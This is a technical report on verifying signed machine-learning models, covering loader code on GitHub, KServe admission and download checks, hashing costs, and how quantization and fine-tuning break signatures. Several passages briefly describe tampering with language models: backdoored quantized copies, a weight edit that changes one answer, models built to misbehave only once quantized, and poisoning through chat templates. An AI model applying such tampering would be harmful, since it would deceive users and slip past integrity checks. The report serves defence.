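Developers can verify a model in their own code even if the library doesn't. An October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that they rarely do, at least when they use models with known security problems.

The researchers started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that were in a database of security warnings in January 2026. They searched public code on GitHub for the models' exact names and found 21,313 references to 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 5,040 repositories.

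To see how programs used the models, the researchers kept only non-test Python files, which left 1,156 files from 817 repositories. They converted the files into graphs that show how data moves through a program and which conditions control each step. They traced each model's name through the graphs and used a pattern-finding program to identify the most common sequences for each library.

After patterns contained in larger ones were removed, 195 remained. None included a hash comparison or a check of the model's origin. In one common pattern, the program passed the model's name directly to a loading function. Other programs had an `if` statement before the loading step, but for practical purposes such as choosing between models or checking whether a file was already on disk.

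Some of the 817 repositories may still have verified a model. The method looked for up to 50 frequent patterns per library, so it could miss a check that only a few developers had written. It would also miss a team that ran the OpenSSF tool from a shell script before starting its Python program. The study is therefore good evidence that checks inside Python code are uncommon, but it doesn't measure the percentage of applications that verify models.

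The sample may also understate how careful developers are, because every program in it refers to a model with a security warning. Developers who check signatures might be more likely to notice such a warning and choose another model.

### How often did applications use the safer settings?

Nguyen and colleagues also examined whether programs loaded flagged models in ways that could trigger the reported problem. They found 554 relevant loading paths (routes through the code by which a program loads a model) and judged 553 unsafe. In 533 of these, opening the model file could run hidden code.

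In 272 of the 533 cases, the program used a loading function that the researchers judged to have no suitable safeguard. In the other 261, the developer had turned off an available safeguard or left it unspecified. Separately, 48 paths through Transformers explicitly allowed the publisher's code to run.

The figure of 553 probably overstates the danger for people with up-to-date software. It counts a call to `torch.load` as unsafe if the call doesn't mention `weights_only`, but PyTorch has used the restricted mode by default since version 2.6. The 16 Keras cases were also counted as unsafe because the programs didn't mention `safe_mode`, although the danger the researchers describe arises when a developer sets it to `False`. Older software may still be vulnerable, and many projects are slow to update.

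Signatures wouldn't necessarily have kept these models out. One of them, a sentiment-analysis model, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 GitHub repositories. The warning about it was for code that could run when the file was opened. If the publisher had signed the file, it would have passed a signature check, and the user would still have needed a security scan or a safer format.

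### Who is responsible for the check?

Nguyen and colleagues found that none of the frameworks, the hub or the users takes full responsibility for security. Frameworks offer protective settings but make many of them optional. Hugging Face advises users to choose trusted sources, review code and pin a commit, but doesn't require it. The hub displays security warnings on a model's page, which programs bypass when they download the model by name. Application developers often accept the loading function's defaults.

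An ordinary software project can keep a lockfile, which records the exact packages it uses and their hashes. The researchers argue that models, by contrast, have no mechanism for binding a name to a verified hash. This is slightly overstated, since Hugging Face users can pin a commit and NIM has checksums for the models on its built-in list. But these protections don't identify the signer, and a developer who passes only a name to `from_pretrained` doesn't get them.

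They recommend showing a warning or requiring approval when a program requests a flagged model. A signature check would fit well in the same place in the code. Programs for Keras, TensorFlow and several other frameworks often call Hugging Face's download functions, so a change to those functions could reach users of many frameworks.

### Google's plans for built-in signing

Google set out plans in 2023 and again in April 2025 to build signing and verification into machine-learning frameworks.

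Most of what has shipped so far is the OpenSSF tool, which users have to run separately. Kaggle's optional signing feature is part of a library, but it signs uploads and doesn't verify models as they load. Built-in checks in frameworks such as PyTorch were still a possibility when Maruseac discussed them in July 2026.

PyTorch may not be the easiest place to add signature checks. The `torch.load` function usually receives the location of one file, without the repository it came from, the revision the user wanted, or the identity of the expected signer. The user would have to supply this information, and PyTorch would need access to the signature as well as the weights.

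Hugging Face's download library already has the repository name and revision, and could download model.sig with the other files. But to detect later changes to the cache, it would have to verify the files against the signature again each time it passed them from the cache to a framework.

Transformers could check the signature immediately before loading, as CoSAI recommends, because `from_pretrained` receives the model's name and controls when to read the weights. With Granite, for example, a user could specify IBM's email address and login service once, and Transformers could check the signature against them each time it loaded the model. That would protect users of Transformers, but not those who load the same files with another library.

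## Can a serving platform refuse an unsigned model, and what does the check cost?

Serving platforms can refuse unsigned models, but as of December 2026 companies have to set this up themselves. It works best for models packaged as container images, because a Kubernetes cluster can check those with the tools it uses for other software. For models that arrive as ordinary files, the main option is a Sigstore add-on that Red Hat still classed as a preview in August 2026. The check can add almost no time if the software hashes the files while it downloads them.

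A check in the serving platform also covers every loading library at once, since it happens before any of them reads the files.

### How a model server starts on Kubernetes

The serving platform KServe typically starts a model like this:

1. An engineer submits a request that names the model by its address. The address might begin with `s3://` for a storage bucket or `hf://` for Hugging Face.
2. KServe turns the request into a description of a pod, which is a group of containers that run together on one machine. It adds a helper container, the storage initializer.
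3. The cluster's admission controllers examine the description and accept or refuse the pod.
4. The storage initializer starts, downloads the model into a folder that the pod's containers share, and exits.
5. The model server starts and reads the files.

Admission control happens in the third step, before the model is downloaded. Tools such as Kyverno and Sigstore's policy controller can therefore check the model server's container image but not the model, which appears in the description only as an address. NVIDIA's NIM containers pose the same problem when they download their own weights.

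An admission tool could look up the address, query a signature service about the files there, and write their digest into the pod's description. But Kliukovkin points out that the download happens later, and someone could change the files in between. Only software that handles the downloaded files can compare them with the digest.

### Sigstore's model validation operator

An operator is a program that adds a feature to a Kubernetes cluster. Sigstore's model validation operator gets around the timing problem by using admission only to insert an extra step, which then checks the files inside the pod. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* walks through version 1.0.1:

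1. Someone signs the model with the OpenSSF tool and puts the model and model.sig on a storage volume that the cluster can reach.
2. An administrator installs the operator with one command and writes a policy, called a ModelValidation. The policy gives the location of the model, the location of the signature, and the expected signer.
3. An engineer adds the label `validation.rhtas.redhat.com/ml: "true"` to the pod that will serve the model.
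4. When someone creates the pod, the operator finds the label and adds an init container, which has to finish before the main container can start.
5. The init container runs the OpenSSF tool on the files. If verification succeeds, the model server starts. If it fails, the init container stops with an error and the pod never starts.

An unsigned model should fail too, because the tool would find no signature at the location in the policy.

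The biggest limit is that the label is optional. A pod without it starts with no check, and adding the label to a running pod has no effect until someone recreates the pod. An administrator could write a separate admission rule that refuses any model server without the label, but Sigstore's walkthrough doesn't include one.

Version 1.0.1 also allowed only one policy in each namespace, a section of a cluster that often belongs to one team. Because each policy specifies one model and one signer, a team serving both IBM's Granite and its own fine-tuned model would have needed two namespaces. Sigstore called this version an early proof of concept with alpha status.

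The operator checks only files on a mounted volume. Kliukovkin notes that it has no connection to KServe's download step, so it can't identify the model KServe is about to fetch from a bucket or from Hugging Face. It also can't pin a model to an expected digest.

### Has the operator matured since?

A later README, *model validation operator*, in a copy from March 2026, describes a label whose value is now the name of a policy, so two pods in one namespace can apparently use different policies. But the administrator still has to enter the locations of the model and signature by hand, and a policy still works only within its own namespace. The policy also has no status fields, so the administrator can't check it to see which pods passed.

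The label has changed to `validation.ml.sigstore.dev/ml`. A team that upgraded the operator but kept the old label would presumably get no check and no error message.

Red Hat includes the operator in its signing product, Trusted Artifact Signer. Version 1.4 of the product contains version 1.1.1 of the operator (Red Hat, *Appendix A. Trusted Artifact Signer components and version numbers*). The release notes list model signing and verification as a Technology Preview (Red Hat, *Chapter 1. Introduction*), and Red Hat doesn't recommend such features for production (Red Hat, *Chapter 2. Technology previews*).

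The operator still had that status on August 5, 2026, when the company issued Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:50911* (2026), a security advisory for version 1.4.3.

Checks on container images are further along. In the same 1.4 release, Red Hat made Sigstore's policy controller generally available on OpenShift, its version of Kubernetes. The controller isn't automatic either. According to Red Hat's *The Sigstore Admission Controller*, administrators typically use labels to choose which namespaces it covers, but they can also have it cover all namespaces except those they exclude.

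### Four ways to deliver a model in KServe

Kliukovkin, a KServe contributor, compared four ways in which KServe can deliver a model and asked whether an admission tool could tie the request to the files that arrive. The answer depends on which program fetches the model:

| How the model arrives | Start of the address | What fetches it | Does the machine keep a copy? | Can admission tie the request to the files? |
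|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container image that runs beside the model server (a modelcar) | `oci://` | The container runtime | Yes | Yes |
| Container image mounted as a read-only volume | `oci+native://` | Kubernetes itself | Yes | Yes |
| Container image that the storage initializer unpacks | `oci+fetch://` | The storage initializer | No | No |
| Ordinary files in a bucket or on Hugging Face | `s3://`, `gs://`, `hf://` | The storage initializer | No | No |

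With a modelcar or an image volume, the pod's description refers to the model as a container image. The admission tool can check that image's signature, and Kubernetes then fetches the same image, provided the reference includes a digest instead of a tag, which can be moved to a different image.

Packaging a model as an OCI artifact is therefore not enough to have it checked at admission. With `oci+fetch://`, the model is in a container image, but the storage initializer fetches it after admission. This method exists for clusters too old to mount images as volumes, a feature Kubernetes turned on by default in version 1.35 and declared stable in 1.36.

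KServe has a cluster-wide setting that determines how it handles a plain `oci://` address. If an administrator changed that setting to the fetch method, admission tools would no longer be able to check models at those addresses, even though the addresses would look the same.

KServe had merged the image-volume method by July 2026, while the fetch method was still under review. Kliukovkin wrote both methods and the proposal for a check during download, so he has an interest in the comparison. But the comparison's main conclusion follows from the order of the steps and doesn't depend on his measurements.

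### A cluster that refuses unsigned models

Kliukovkin reported that, in July 2026, Kyverno and Sigstore's policy controller needed custom configuration to find models mounted as image volumes. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026), published that November, gives a working example using Kyverno 1.19.1 on a cluster with no internet access.

The policy admits a pod only if its model meets four conditions:

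- The image comes from the cluster's internal registry, and the pod refers to it by digest.
- The image has a signature from the key of the cluster's operator, here meaning the people who run it.
- The model has a bill of materials, a list of its components and their licenses, signed with the same key.
- The bill of materials gives the model's license as Apache 2.0 or MIT.

An automated test submits seven pods every day and on every change. One meets all the conditions, and each of the other six breaks a rule. In a run on October 18, 2026, the cluster admitted the valid pod and refused a pod with an unsigned model and a pod whose model was signed with an untrusted key.

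The cluster also refused a test model that was signed with the trusted key, because its bill of materials listed a GPL license. A policy that checked only signatures would have accepted it.

Mikhalev's example shows that a cluster can refuse unsigned models with software available today. But the people who run the cluster sign the models themselves, so someone would still have to check the publisher's signature before bringing a model in.

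Experience with ordinary container images suggests that many companies won't go to this trouble. Kubernetes has signed its own images since version 1.24, and projects can also attach signed records of how they built an image. To check such a record, users need to know, for every project they rely on, who builds the image, which identity signs the record, and which source repository it should name. Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026) reports that few people do this in practice. It gives no figures and describes build records rather than plain signatures, but anyone verifying models from many publishers would face much the same work.

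### The proposal to check models during download

Most KServe models still arrive as ordinary files, according to Kliukovkin, who has proposed in KServe's RFC (request for comments) 5789 that the storage initializer check them. The storage initializer is the last part of KServe to handle every downloaded file before the model server does.

An engineer would add a verification section to the request for a model, which could contain an expected digest, a signature policy, or both. Because a model is usually a folder, the digest would cover the list of its files and their hashes. The signature policy would specify the location of the OMS signature and the expected signer. Clusters without internet access could use a key or certificate instead of keyless signing.

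In "enforce" mode, the storage initializer would stop with an error if the check failed or couldn't finish, and the model server would never start.

This lets an attacker who controls the storage keep a model from starting by deleting its signature. Kliukovkin accepts this as the right tradeoff. It adds little risk in practice, because such an attacker could also delete the model.

In "warn" mode, KServe would start a model that fails the check and record the failure in its status, an event and a metric. Kliukovkin intends this mode to be temporary. Administrators could set a default for the whole cluster and then switch to enforcement one namespace at a time. Only people with cluster-wide permissions could change a namespace's setting, so a team couldn't exempt itself.

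The proposal leaves some cases for later. Pinning doesn't yet work well for Hugging Face addresses that refer to a branch. The developers have to decide whether the signature for an encrypted model should cover the encrypted or the decrypted files. The first version would also exclude `oci+fetch://`, the one container-based method that admission tools can't check.

KServe had not merged the proposal as of July 2026, and there is no public sign that it has since. KServe's documentation lists downloading models and handling authentication among the storage initializer's key capabilities, but not checking signatures. The list is an undated summary, so this is weak evidence.

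The proposal has a precedent. KServe's maintainers have already merged a feature that decrypts models in the storage initializer, so they have accepted that security work can happen there.

### Changes after the check

Under the proposal, KServe would check the files once, before the model server starts. After that, anyone with write access to the shared folder could still replace the weights.

The model server would have read-only access to the folder. But another container in the same pod, or an administrator with permission to run commands inside the pod, might be able to change the files. Kliukovkin's design assumes that these containers and people are trustworthy and relies on other cluster policies to control them.

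Restarts are another weakness. If only the model server crashes, Kubernetes restarts it without rerunning the storage initializer. The server then reads the same folder without a new check, possibly months after the first one.

Checking the files repeatedly would narrow this gap. Sigstore's operator has a prototype mode that runs repeated checks from a second container in the pod, and Kliukovkin leaves the idea for future work in KServe. Each check rereads the whole model, so the time it takes depends heavily on disk speed.

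### How much time does checking add?

Kliukovkin timed SHA-256 hashing on a rented Amazon server with eight virtual processors, 32 GB of memory, and a disk limited to 125 MiB per second. The test files were 2, 14 and 140 GB, about the size of models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters at two bytes each. The files were almost entirely random data, which doesn't matter because hashing time depends on the number of bytes.

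The table gives the median times in seconds:

| Method | 2 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download only | 1.4 | 190.3 | 2,220.4 |
| Hash during the download | 2.3 | 190.4 | 2,219.8 |
| Hash in a separate pass afterwards | 3.3 | 203.6 | 3,406.8 |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the total time at 14 GB and 140 GB. At 140 GB the median was slightly shorter than for the plain download, which is ordinary variation. Hashing in a separate pass added 7.0% at 14 GB and 53.4% at 140 GB. The 2 GB results are too noisy to be useful because the transfer took only a few seconds.

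The separate pass is slow mainly because the computer has to read the model from the disk again. At 140 GB it added 1,186 seconds, or almost 20 minutes. The disk's limit of 125 MiB per second is about 131 MB per second, so one full read of the file takes at least

140,000 MB ÷ 131 MB per second ≈ 1,068 seconds.

That accounts for about 90% of the added time. The 14 GB test gives a rough estimate of the rest. That file fit in the server's memory, so the server could hash it without rereading the disk, and the separate pass took 13.3 seconds, or about 1 GB per second. At that speed, hashing 140 GB would take about 133 seconds. Reading and hashing together would then take about 1,201 seconds, close to the measured 1,186.

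It also explains why hashing during the download added no time. The 140 GB model arrived at only about 63 MB per second, and the processor could hash roughly 16 times as fast, so it spent most of its time waiting for data.

Sigstore's operator can't take advantage of this, because it checks files that are already on a volume. On a server like Kliukovkin's, its check would delay each start of a pod with a 140 GB model by up to about 20 minutes. A check built into the storage initializer would avoid almost all of that delay, which is the best practical argument for the KServe proposal.

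Kliukovkin timed only the hashing, not the signature check itself or, with keyless signing, any requests to Sigstore's services. Those steps don't take longer for larger models, so they are unlikely to matter for a 40-minute download, but they could be noticeable for a small model that starts in seconds.

The percentages also depend on the hardware. A faster disk would shorten the separate pass. With a much faster disk and network, the model could arrive faster than one processor core can hash it, so hashing during the download would start to add time.

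### Does switching to container images cost time?

A company could instead package its models as container images and check them at admission. This adds no second pass over the files in the storage initializer, but it changes how long a model takes to start. Kliukovkin measured the time until the server could answer its first request, using the same kind of server and files, but didn't time `oci+fetch://`.

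| Delivery method | 14 GB, first start | 14 GB, later start | 140 GB, first start | 140 GB, later start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image volume | 443 s | 11 s | 4,586 s | 12 s |
| Modelcar | 363 s | 15 s | 4,603 s | 16 s |
| Ordinary files from storage | 138 s | 128 s | 2,319 s | 2,442 s |

At 140 GB, the first start takes about twice as long with a container image as with ordinary files, because the machine writes the compressed image to disk and then unpacks it to a second location. Later starts on the same machine take seconds because the model is already there. With ordinary files, KServe downloads everything again at each start.

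Kliukovkin concludes that container images are the better choice whenever a machine starts the same model more than once. His figures support this at 140 GB, where two starts take a total of 4,597 seconds with an image volume and 4,760 with ordinary files. But at 14 GB, the image volume's total time isn't lower until the fourth start. Ordinary files had an advantage in the test at that size because the storage server was on the same machine and could keep the model in memory.

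KServe also has an optional feature that copies models to machines in advance, which Kliukovkin didn't test. It could remove much of the speed advantage of container images, though not their advantage at admission.

### Hashing on graphics processors

Graphics processors (GPUs) can hash a model much faster than a single CPU core. An ordinary SHA-256 calculation processes a file in order because each step uses the result of the one before, so the software has to divide the work to use a GPU's thousands of small processing units.

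Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, hash a model's weights using a Merkle tree. Their software splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks in parallel, and then repeatedly hashes the digests in pairs until only one is left.

The software hashes the weights after they reach the GPU's memory. This closes part of the gap between check and use, because it would detect changes made on the disk or on the way to the GPU. It also suits systems that use NVIDIA's GPUDirect to load models straight from storage into the GPU, because an ordinary check would force them to send the weights through the main processor.

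The researchers compared an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU with a 64-core AMD Threadripper PRO 5995WX processor. The fastest version of their GPU software was 11 to 269 times as fast as the processor, with the largest gain for the hash function SHA-3. The gains were smaller for SHA-256 because modern processors have special instructions for it. They were at most about 30 times on the A6000 and reached 52 times on an NVIDIA A100, a data-center GPU.

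These figures somewhat overstate the GPU's advantage, because the processor ran the ordinary sequential calculation, which can't use 64 cores, while the GPU ran the parallel one. Gan and Ghodsi note that processors can run the parallel calculation too, so the gap would probably be smaller if both did. The largest model tested was only 8.6 GB.

Sentry would also need its own signatures. An OMS signature covers file digests, whereas Sentry hashes the weights as they are arranged in GPU memory, so the digests wouldn't match. Because Sentry hashes only what a model loads into the GPU, it wouldn't detect changes to the chat template or the configuration file.

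*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes a similar design for Intel's Xe GPUs. The two Intel researchers write that it cuts the check of a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but they base this on theoretical limits on memory speed, not measured times. They give the speed of the connection between the main processor and the GPU as 32 GB per second, so moving 100 GB across it would alone take about three seconds.

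They also want to eliminate the gap between check and use by hashing the model on the GPU that will run it. Their PyTorch sample code still leaves a gap, because it hashes the model file and then opens the file again to load the model, so an attacker could swap the file in between. Their full design relies on Intel security hardware that would extend protection from the main processor to the GPU, which they describe as a future capability.

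| Work | Hardware | Largest model timed | Hashing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kliukovkin | Intel Xeon Platinum 8375C | 140 GB | About 1 GB per second when the file is in memory (calculated from the 14 GB test) |
| Gan and Ghodsi | NVIDIA RTX A6000 and A100, compared with an AMD Threadripper PRO 5995WX | 8.6 GB | 11 to 269 times the processor's speed on the A6000, and up to 52 times on the A100 with SHA-256 |
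| Spoczynski and Melara | Intel Xe GPUs | None | "Minutes to seconds" for 100 GB, an estimate |

On a server like Kliukovkin's, hashing on a GPU would hardly help. Hashing during the download already adds no time. A separate pass adds 20 minutes, but even instant hashing would save only about two of them, because reading from disk takes the rest.

GPU hashing matters when storage is much faster than hashing on a single processor core. For example, a server that could read 5 GB per second would load a 140 GB model in 28 seconds, but one core would need over two minutes to hash it. Hashing several of the model's files at once on different cores would reduce that time and work with existing OMS signatures. A GPU has the clearest advantage when the weights are already in its memory and a company wants to check them repeatedly while the model is running.

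## Does a signature survive when a model is quantized, fine-tuned or repackaged?

A signature covers the exact bytes of a model's files, so quantizing or fine-tuning the model invalidates the signature, and repackaging often does too. Whoever makes the new copy can sign it, but that signature doesn't show that the copy is faithful to the original. This affects many people who run models on their own computers, because they typically use quantized copies made by third parties.

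### Why small changes break a signature

Quantizing a model rewrites nearly all of its weights, so the new files don't match the digests in the signed manifest. Converting the weights to another file format has the same effect, even if every number stays the same.

If a signature covers the whole model folder, even correcting a typo in the README, the file that describes the model, breaks it. In June 2026, the README of IBM's *granite-4.1-8b* was about a month newer than the configuration and chat template, so IBM would have had to sign the folder again after editing the README.

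A copied signature file can therefore be misleading. In June 2026, Unsloth's copy of IBM's *granite-4.1-3b* included a model.sig file. Its page also had an "unsloth" tag, which Hugging Face normally takes from the README, so Unsloth had probably edited the README. If so, IBM's check would fail even if the weights were identical.

Renaming a file also breaks the standard check, because the manifest lists file names. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) found that a 2-bit copy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 in Ollama's official library was byte-identical to two Hugging Face uploads with unrelated names. A user could still match those copies by digest. A third upload had the same weights but a different digest, because its metadata differed.

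Putting a model in a container image is less of a problem. If the image holds every original file and model.sig, a user can unpack the same folder and check the publisher's signature.

### From IBM's weights to a 4-bit file

Most quantized copies for home use are in GGUF, llama.cpp's single-file format, which Ollama also uses. Patodiya cites an internet scan that found 155,423 publicly reachable Ollama installations.

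IBM's *granite-4.2-8b* is an example of what happens to a signature when a model is quantized. The 4-bit copy is in *granite-4.2-8b-GGUF*, one of many quantized models that bartowski publishes on Hugging Face.

1. IBM publishes the original weights with a keyless signature.
2. bartowski converts the model to GGUF, which combines the weights, tokenizer and chat template in one 17.59 GB file.
3. bartowski runs the model on a sample text to find out which weights affect its output most. The result is called an importance matrix, or imatrix. The sample has 573 chunks of 512 tokens, some from ordinary prose and some from conversations.
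4. Using llama.cpp release b10603, bartowski rounds the weights to fewer bits, with the imatrix as a guide to where accuracy matters most. The recommended version, Q4_K_M, is 5.54 GB, less than a third of the original size.
5. The user downloads that one file.

IBM's manifest lists the original weights files, and the user now has none of them. Fetching IBM's model.sig separately wouldn't help, because the check would fail whether bartowski had quantized the model honestly or inserted a backdoor.

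bartowski links to IBM's original, names the llama.cpp release, and provides the imatrix and the sample text, but doesn't mention a signature. A user who wants to rely on IBM's signature can download the full model, verify it and quantize it at home. That takes more disk space and some technical skill, which many people choose a ready-made copy to avoid.

For Granite 5.0 and later, IBM has switched from keyless signing to a certificate. As of November 2026, IBM tells users on its *Granite trust, safety and security* page to compare the certificate's fingerprints with three values printed there. This comparison matters because the root certificate belongs to DigiCert, which issues certificates to many other companies.

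### What the quantizer's signature would show

If bartowski signed the 4-bit file, users could detect any later change by a hub or mirror. That would be useful to anyone who already trusts bartowski. But it wouldn't prove that the file came from IBM's weights, since a dishonest quantizer could alter the model before signing it.

A copy that is very close to the expected model may still be unsafe. Liu and Tsai edited the numbers that a small Qwen model stores for a single token, changing each by no more than one rounding step. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistical tests for tampering detected the edits. The attack also worked on a second prompt but failed on a third.

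### Can outsiders re-create the most popular copies?

A stricter test is to repeat the quantization and check whether the result matches byte for byte. In a study published in October 2026, Liu and Tsai measured how often publishers provide enough information to do this. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that had no GGUF weights. From each of the remaining 198, which came from 61 publishers, they downloaded only the header of one file.

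Their protocol required four things:

- the full-precision weights
- the version of the quantization software
- the imatrix, if the publisher used one
- the build environment, such as the compiler, its settings and the type of processor

None of the 198 repositories provided all four. The weights and any imatrix were available for 148 of them (74.7%). That count drops to 111 (56.1%) if the repository itself had to include a full-precision GGUF file. Nineteen model pages listed the llama.cpp release, but none listed the compiler, the target processor or the relevant floating-point setting.

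The zero is partly a result of the file format, because GGUF has no standard field for the build environment and no file could have passed on its metadata alone. For 44 of the files, Liu and Tsai also hadn't established that the environment affects the output. The finding is about what publishers record, and some of the files can still be re-created.

The figure is also not a signing rate, because the study didn't count signatures. The test was whether a GGUF file's publisher had kept a complete record of the build, regardless of whether the file was signed.

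### Two missing settings

Liu and Tsai then tried to re-create eight files from four of the repositories, all published by bartowski. They compared the files tensor by tensor (a tensor is one of the arrays of numbers that make up the weights). Using only the information on the model pages, they reproduced one file completely.

The pages left out two settings. One is the recipe, which gives the precision of each tensor. The label "Q4_K_M" suggests a standard recipe, but bartowski often stores some tensors at higher precision.

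The other is floating-point contraction, which determines whether the processor calculates a × b + c in one step or two. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. In two steps, it rounds the product from 1.0201 to 1.02 before subtracting and gets 0. In one step, it rounds only at the end and gets 0.0001. Differences like this can make the quantizer choose a different scale for a block of weights, which changes the bytes in the file.

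With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched exactly on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers. Five matched on arm64, the kind in recent Macs. These are the x86 results:

| Model and file type | Tensors in the file | Matched using the model page | Matched with the recipe added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 |
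| Qwen3.5 2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

On x86, the recipe alone accounted for the six new matches, because the newer llama.cpp release doesn't use contraction there by default. On arm64, none of the Q4_K_M files matched without the contraction setting. The recipe was missing from the model pages, but anyone can read it from the header of the finished file.

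The one failure on x86 came from an older llama.cpp release that adapts its code to the machine that builds it, and Liu and Tsai never found the right environment. The two additional failures on arm64 were trivial because each file differed in only one tensor, where blocks of zeros had different bytes but the same value.

Liu and Tsai also reproduced bartowski's Q4_K_M copy of Granite 4.2 3B. The information on the model page was enough to reproduce 263 of the copy's 363 tensors, and the recipe supplied what was needed for the other 100. bartowski used the same llama.cpp release for the 8B model, so an outsider could probably reproduce that copy too, but Liu and Tsai didn't try.

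These are favorable cases, because bartowski discloses more than most publishers, including the imatrix, which was essential. Providing only the sample text used to compute it is not enough. When Liu and Tsai recomputed an imatrix from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly, and using it changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

### Three remedies

The original publisher can quantize the model and sign the result. This is the easiest option for users because they need to trust only the publisher they already rely on. NVIDIA signs models after optimizing and packaging them, so its signature covers the files that users download.

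IBM also makes its own GGUF files. Its public repository, *gguf*, describes an automated process that converts selected Granite models and supports 14 quantized formats for the language models. The summary of the process covers conversion, testing and publication but doesn't mention signing, though IBM may sign the files separately. Official copies can't meet every need. bartowski offers 23 quantized versions of the 8B model, and people often want quantized copies of models whose developers release none.

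**Signed records of the transformation.** Whoever quantizes a model can sign a statement listing the digests of the original and the quantized copy, along with the recipe, imatrix and build environment. This commits the signer to a specific claim that others can test, but until someone tests it, users have to trust the signer.

Existing formats don't require enough detail for such a test. Liu and Tsai examined a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft records digests of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantization tool, but doesn't require the imatrix. The tool's digest also doesn't provide enough information to build an equivalent tool for another kind of computer.

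Other parties can independently repeat the quantization and publish signed results in a transparency log, where users can look them up. Debian, a Linux distribution, has shown that this kind of re-creation can work on a large scale, since more than 96% of the packages in one of its releases can be rebuilt byte for byte.

In a separate experiment, turning off contraction in llama.cpp produced identical files on both tested platforms for all four formats. It hardly affected quality. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A proposal to turn contraction off by default was still open in September 2026.

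Rebuilders can't save much effort by checking a random sample. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks of weights. If 100 blocks were altered, rebuilders could have to check about 810,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one block were altered, they would have to check 95% of the model for the same chance.

| Remedy | Who has to act | What the user still has to trust | Main limit |
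|---|---|---|---|
| Official signed quantization | The original publisher | The publisher | Covers only the formats the publisher offers |
| Signed record of the transformation | The quantizer | The quantizer, until someone tests the claim | Current formats omit needed details |
| Independent re-creation | The quantizer and at least one rebuilder | The original model and at least one honest rebuilder | Needs a repeatable process and complete inputs |

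Official signed copies are the best choice for the most popular formats, because users are protected without waiting for anyone to re-create the copy. For everything else, signed records and re-creation work best together, because anyone re-creating a copy needs the information in its record.

None of the three protects against a malicious original. Liu and Tsai point to an attack in which the publisher prepares a model that behaves normally at full precision but misbehaves when someone quantizes it honestly. Re-creating the quantized copy would reproduce the bad behavior exactly.

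A faithful copy may also not work. Patodiya tested 305 versions of models in Ollama's official library in August 2026, and seven each solved at most six of 164 programming tasks. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and all five matched the library's versions tensor for tensor, so the files were exact but badly quantized. For a 2-bit copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, adding an imatrix raised the score from 0 to between 106 and 113. Publishers should therefore test a quantized copy before they sign it.

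### Fine-tuned models, adapters and merges

Fine-tuning is harder to check than quantization. An outsider would need the training data, the settings and often expensive hardware to repeat it, and small numerical differences could still change the result. In practice, users have to rely on the fine-tuner's signature and a record of the base model.

Statistical tests can help check that record. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a test that can indicate whether one model descends from another by looking for patterns in the weights that persist through common kinds of further training. Confirming a model's ancestor doesn't rule out a backdoor, however.

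An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behavior without changing the original files. The base model's signature therefore stays valid, but it doesn't cover the adapter. Signing the two separately wouldn't show that they belong together. Spoczynski and Melara argue that signatures should bind the adapter to its base model. An adapter's publisher could do this by including the base model's digest in the signed manifest. If someone later merges the adapter into the base weights, the result is a new model and needs a new signature.

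Some merged models combine the weights of several parent models, often from different publishers. None of the parents' signatures covers the result. Whoever merges them would have to sign a record listing every parent's digest and the exact merge method. Merging is usually plain arithmetic, so outsiders should be able to repeat it more easily than fine-tuning.

### Signing only some of the files

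If only the weights are signed, someone can still change the model's behavior through its chat template, configuration or code. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, changed what users saw by altering other files supplied with a model. Signing only the weights didn't reliably prevent this, but signing the whole package would.

Even accidentally omitting a chat template can greatly reduce a model's performance. Patodiya tested two GGUF copies of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B that had no chat template, and they solved 16 and 18 of 164 programming tasks. With the correct template and the same weights, they solved 98 and 101.

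OMS covers the whole folder by default, so partial signing happens mainly when a publisher excludes files or an application gets some files from elsewhere. GGUF has an advantage because a signature on its single file also covers the template inside. However, the software that runs the model can use a different template, as Patodiya's test did, and the signature wouldn't cover that template.

As in the GPT-2 example, a signature on the whole folder fails the standard check when a user downloads only part of it. bartowski's page for the 8B model lists 24 GGUF files, totaling about 140 GB, and gives a command for downloading just one. Signing each GGUF file separately would therefore be better. This wouldn't let an attacker mix parts from different releases, because each file is a complete model.

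## What stands in the way of verification by default?

The biggest obstacle is that software can't determine from a model's name who should have signed the model. Even if it could, a loading library that rejected unsigned models would probably reject nearly everything on Hugging Face. Some engineers also see no need for signatures because they already pin digests.

### A name doesn't identify the signer

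According to Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification*, users need to know the signer's identity before they can verify anything. With keyless signing, they need both the signer's login, such as an email address, and the login service that confirmed it, as in IBM's instructions for Granite. If the check covered only the email address, an attacker might get a valid certificate for that address through a different login service.

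The identity is longer when an automated workflow signs the model. The GitHub example in Sigstore's documentation for version 1.1.1 of the signing tool includes the organization, repository, workflow file and branch. If the publisher renamed the workflow file, the identity would change, and users' checks against the old one would fail.

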